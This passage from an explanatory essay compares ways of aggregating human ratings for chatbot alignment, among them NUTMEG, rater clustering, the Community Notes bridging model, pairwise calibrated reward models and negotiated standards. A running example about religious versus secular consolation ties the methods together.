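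Separate questions also make room for the conditions that people attach to their wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed how 1,500 PRISM participants said a chatbot should behave. Some wanted one thing by default and another on request, such as a chatbot that never sounds human unless the user asks it to. A choice between two replies can't record this condition, or whether the person is choosing for herself or for the public. (The survey invited participants to say how behaviour should vary with the context, so it probably prompted some of these answers.)

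Even the question about correctness needs more detail. Truthfulness was the most common request, from 49% of participants, but some wanted claims with sources, some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted to hear unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also report that fewer than a quarter of participants requested each of the other values, and conclude that different people want different things. This is weaker evidence of disagreement, because people who don't mention a value may still want it. For example, only four of the 339 people who mentioned politeness opposed it. People disagreed much more clearly about human-like behaviour, which 131 asked for and 76 rejected.

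One participant wanted answers that matched their religious views. With separate questions, that wish would go into the participant's profile, and the chatbot could act on it as long as raters found religious replies acceptable. But a majority can still decide what counts as acceptable. If 60 of 100 raters thought a chatbot should never offer a prayer, a user who wanted one wouldn't get it. Chua and colleagues asked Malaysians about acceptability, but they too counted a reply as acceptable only if most of its raters did.

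### A separate standard for each group

Asking better questions doesn't show which raters answered carefully. Dawid and Skene's procedure estimates this by comparing each rater with everyone else, which made the two religious raters in the earlier example look careless. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, avoid this by letting each group have a correct answer of its own. Their model works as follows:

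1. Every item has one true label for each group. For the two consolations, the label could be "secular" for secular raters and "religious" for religious raters.
2. Every rater has some probability of paying attention to an item, which is the measure of her competence.
3. If she pays attention, she gives her group's label. If she doesn't, she answers by habit, for example by usually picking the first reply.
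4. The model looks for the attention probabilities and habits that make the recorded answers most probable, and infers each group's labels along with them.

Two religious raters who agree with each other 82% of the time can then count as careful, even if they disagree with the other eight raters about every consolation.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the groups disagreed about more items, majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method became worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers, though fewer of the minority's. Its estimates of raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one true label for everyone. The test conditions were favourable to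 NUTMEG because the simulated raters' behaviour matched its assumptions and the model was given each rater's group.

The model needs many more labels per item when the minority is small. When a minority made up 30% of the raters, five labels per item were enough for the model to get 92% of its answers right. When the minority made up 10%, the model needed more than 15. Five randomly chosen raters have a 59% chance of including nobody from a 10% minority, so it makes more sense to recruit extra raters from the minority than to collect more labels from everyone.

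Results with real raters were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used people's ratings of how polite or offensive various texts were, and grouped the raters by gender, age, race or education. A classifier trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than classifiers trained in other ways, but it didn't predict offensiveness ratings significantly better. They suggest this was because the groups didn't differ systematically about what was offensive. They also left out groups that supplied 5% or less of the labels, so the experiment had no separate standard for the smallest minorities.

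This approach treats good consolation as whatever a user's group agrees on, which works badly for people who disagree with their group. Suppose a company lists a rater as religious, and she agrees with the other religious raters on 60 ordinary pairs but prefers secular consolation in the other 40. A rater who read only one pair in five and answered the rest at random would also match the group on about 60% of pairs (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). The model would therefore estimate that she ignored about four pairs in five, although she read them all.

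Grouping people by their answers instead of their demographics could avoid this mistake. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measure how much each pair of raters agrees, beyond chance, on the items both have labelled. They then use an algorithm to cluster raters who tend to agree, take a majority vote within each cluster on each item, and train a language model to predict the clusters' labels. In a collection of Nigerian Pidgin posts, 11 raters formed clusters of three, three and five.

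Belay and colleagues report that this method often predicted labels better than training on a single majority vote. For English hate speech, the score rose from 47.4 to 73.6 out of 100. But 25 of their 40 datasets had no more raters in total than labelled each item, so each rater was treated as a separate cluster. Only the other 15 tested the clustering.

The results also don't show that minorities fared better, because the researchers combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and compared the outcome with the original majority label. If the eight secular raters formed two clusters and the two religious raters formed a third, the religious raters would lose every consolation pair by two clusters to one. A developer could avoid this by skipping the final vote and using the cluster that best fits each user.

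Clustering can also miss a disagreement about a rare subject. In the example of ten raters, two people with the same standard agree on 82% of pairs. If only two pairs in 100 concern consolation, a religious and a secular rater still agree on about 81%. An algorithm would be unlikely to separate them, so the religious raters would probably end up in a cluster where secular raters outvote them.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

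Instead of keeping groups apart, developers can look for replies that appeal to people on opposite sides. The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes, in which users of the social network X write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. Other users rate the notes, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, explain how it predicts each rating:

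rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater term measures how lenient a rater is. The two factors give the rater and the note positions on a line, which the model learns from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term measures the appeal that remains after the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint.

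Suppose 80 raters have a factor of +1 and 20 have a factor of −1. The overall mean is 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), and nobody is unusually lenient or strict. The model could then fit two notes like this:

| | Found helpful by the 80 | Found helpful by the 20 | Overall share | Note factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.25 |

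More people like Note A, but viewpoint explains all of its support (0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 for one side, and 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0 for the other). Note B has the higher note term because it appeals equally to both sides. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) likewise explains that a split vote produces a large note factor, while approval from both sides produces a large note term. Wojcik and colleagues strengthen this effect by penalizing large note terms five times as heavily as large factors, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. In their version, a note needs a term of at least 0.40 to be published.

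The note term therefore looks like quality with viewpoint removed. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls it "the latent quality of the Note", while *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) more cautiously calls it a note's "perceived overall helpfulness". The more cautious description is better, because a note can mislead people on both sides.

Removing viewpoint also requires deciding which viewpoint is neutral. The note term predicts the reaction of a rater whose factor is zero. If zero moved from the midpoint between the two sides to the average rater, the 80 would have a factor of 0.4 and the 20 a factor of −1.6. Note A's term would then be 0.3, higher than Note B's. Both solutions fit the ratings equally well, so the penalties determine where zero falls. In this example, the penalty on note terms is lower with zero at the midpoint, but the penalty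 on rater factors is lower with zero at the average rater, who is closer to the majority.

There is good evidence that this way of selecting notes can work. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users and compared the notes it selected with notes that at least 84% of raters had found helpful. Democrats rated the selected notes about three percentage points more helpful than the comparison notes, and Republicans about ten points more. People who saw the selected notes were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for those who saw the comparison notes. The researchers also used this survey to choose their algorithm, and choosing an algorithm by its results tends to exaggerate its advantage. In a later survey, people who saw selected notes were 26% less likely to agree, though those notes had passed a lower threshold.

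For consolation, the method would give both the secular and the religious reply large factors, because they divide people. An open reply that asks the user what gives her strength could please both sides and get the highest note term, and it would make a good default for a stranger. But if developers hid every reply below a threshold, as Community Notes hides notes, a religious user couldn't get religious consolation even by asking for it. Community Notes has a reason to hide divisive notes, because everyone who sees a post sees the same note. That reason doesn't apply to a private reply, which only one person reads.

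The method can also miss important disagreements. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to about 213 million ratings, giving each rater and note two factors instead of one. The first corresponded to the political left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second factor and 11.7% of those with the most. The one-factor model scored the notes with the most disagreement as less helpful, without showing that raters at one end of the second factor supported them.

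Adding a second factor would not by itself get these notes published, because their note terms stayed low. Andreou and Sirivianos accept that some may really be less helpful. But the result shows how a model can score a difference in taste as low quality. Suppose a chatbot's model had only one factor, for politics, and religious raters made up 20% of both the left and the right. If the other 80% on each side disliked religious consolation, the model would give it a low note term, just as it would a badly written reply.

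Minorities can lose influence in other ways too. Wojcik and colleagues fit the model twice, and before the second fit they drop raters whose early ratings match the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Only notes with a clear verdict count, so raters aren't dropped for disagreeing about notes the model recognizes as divisive, but a minority can still be dropped if the factor doesn't capture its disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026) that moderation by consensus pressures minority raters to adopt the majority's view.

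A small language community may have too few raters to get its notes published. X published 7.76% of the notes written in Greek, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the shortage of raters explained the gap.

### A set of rewards instead of one

Looking for replies that appeal to everyone leaves out those that only some people want. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep such replies by training several weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the reward models that score one reply higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

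Suppose 70% of people prefer the secular consolation and 30% the religious one. A reward model that favours the secular reply, with a weight of 0.7, and another that favours the religious reply, with a weight of 0.3, are perfectly calibrated for this pair. A single reward model has to favour one of them. If it favours the secular reply, it represents 100% of people as preferring it, and its squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. (A Bradley-Terry model can predict the 70% with a reward gap of 0.85, but a chatbot trained to maximize that reward would still give the secular reply most of the time.)

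The method requires data on how the votes split, but not on who cast each vote. Developers train a first reward model on the vote shares, measure where it is wrong, and train a second to correct those errors. They then adjust the weights and repeat. In tests on four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to get a lower error than any single one could achieve. The error measures only which reply a model ranks higher, not the probabilities it predicts. In one of the datasets, the preferences came from other models' scores instead of people.

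The method can't recover the real groups without data on who made each choice. Suppose 70% of people also prefer short answers to a question about history. The 30% who want religious consolation might all want long answers. Or they might all want short answers, while another 30% want secular consolation and long answers, and the remaining 40% want secular consolation and short answers. Both populations split 70–30 on each question, so a set of reward models that fits one also fits the other. A religious user who likes short answers could find that the only reward model favouring religious replies also favours long ones.

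Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove "outlier" reward models, which disagree with the population unusually often, in case they represent extreme views. In the consolation example, the secular model disagrees with 30% of people and the religious model with 70%. Under one threshold they analyse, a model is an outlier if its disagreement rate is more than twice that of the best possible model plus an allowance for calibration error. The allowance is zero here, so the religious model would be removed, leaving only the secular one. In a dataset with many other disagreements, the two models' rates would be closer and the religious model would probably be kept.

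Even a perfectly calibrated set of reward models can serve people badly, depending on how developers use it. If the chatbot picks a reward model at random according to the weights, a secular user gets the secular reply 70% of the time and a religious user gets the religious reply 30% of the time. As a result, 58% of people get the reply they want (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if everyone got the secular reply. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing users several replies or letting them choose a perspective, and either would give everyone access to the reply they want.

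Calibration doesn't separate quality from taste, because it treats every preference as something to represent. If 30% of people thought that 17 × 24 was 398, a calibrated set would give their answer a weight of 0.3, so developers would need a separate check for correctness. Halpern and colleagues also accept that matching the population may be inappropriate for highly contested issues, where a neutral answer is often safer.

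### Standards that people negotiate

Counting preferences more carefully doesn't settle which ones a chatbot should follow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. It also argues that "all relevant stakeholders" should negotiate and agree on these standards.

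A standard for consoling people might tell the chatbot to acknowledge the loss, to assume neither faith nor the lack of it, and to use religious language if the user says she finds comfort in it. It might also forbid claims to know what happens after death. Quality then means meeting the standard. A rater who calls a reply good because it sounds warm is mistaken if the reply ignores what the user said about her faith, even if most raters agree with him.

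The people who negotiate this standard should include bereaved people from several religions and from none, since they have the most at stake. Chaplains and grief counsellors could describe what tends to help or hurt, and the developers could explain what the chatbot can do reliably. Different people would negotiate the standard for a chatbot with a different role. For example, members of a church could agree that its chatbot should offer prayers by default, which would be wrong for a hospital's chatbot.

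People can often agree on a rule even if they would vote differently on every reply. Suppose 80 people in a group of 100 are secular and always choose secular consolation for themselves. They still have a reason to accept a rule that a chatbot follows each user's own beliefs, because the rule also protects them from religious replies they don't want. A reward model trained on their choices between replies would not learn that they accept this rule.

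Negotiation can still leave people out. If everyone has to agree, one person who thinks a chatbot should never mention religion can block the rule. If a majority is enough, the same 80 people can outvote the other 20 on the rules as well as on the replies. A company that pays for the process can withdraw or write the final text itself, and bereaved people have much less bargaining power. A religious leader doesn't necessarily speak for every member, and some members may find a prayer from a machine offensive. People from small religions may have no organization to represent them.

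Developers would also need raters or software to apply the standard to millions of replies, an approach called prescriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines inevitably have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment. For example, the standard might not specify whether a user who mentions her mother's church funeral counts as having said that she finds comfort in religion. If most raters are secular, their preferences could determine which reply she gets.
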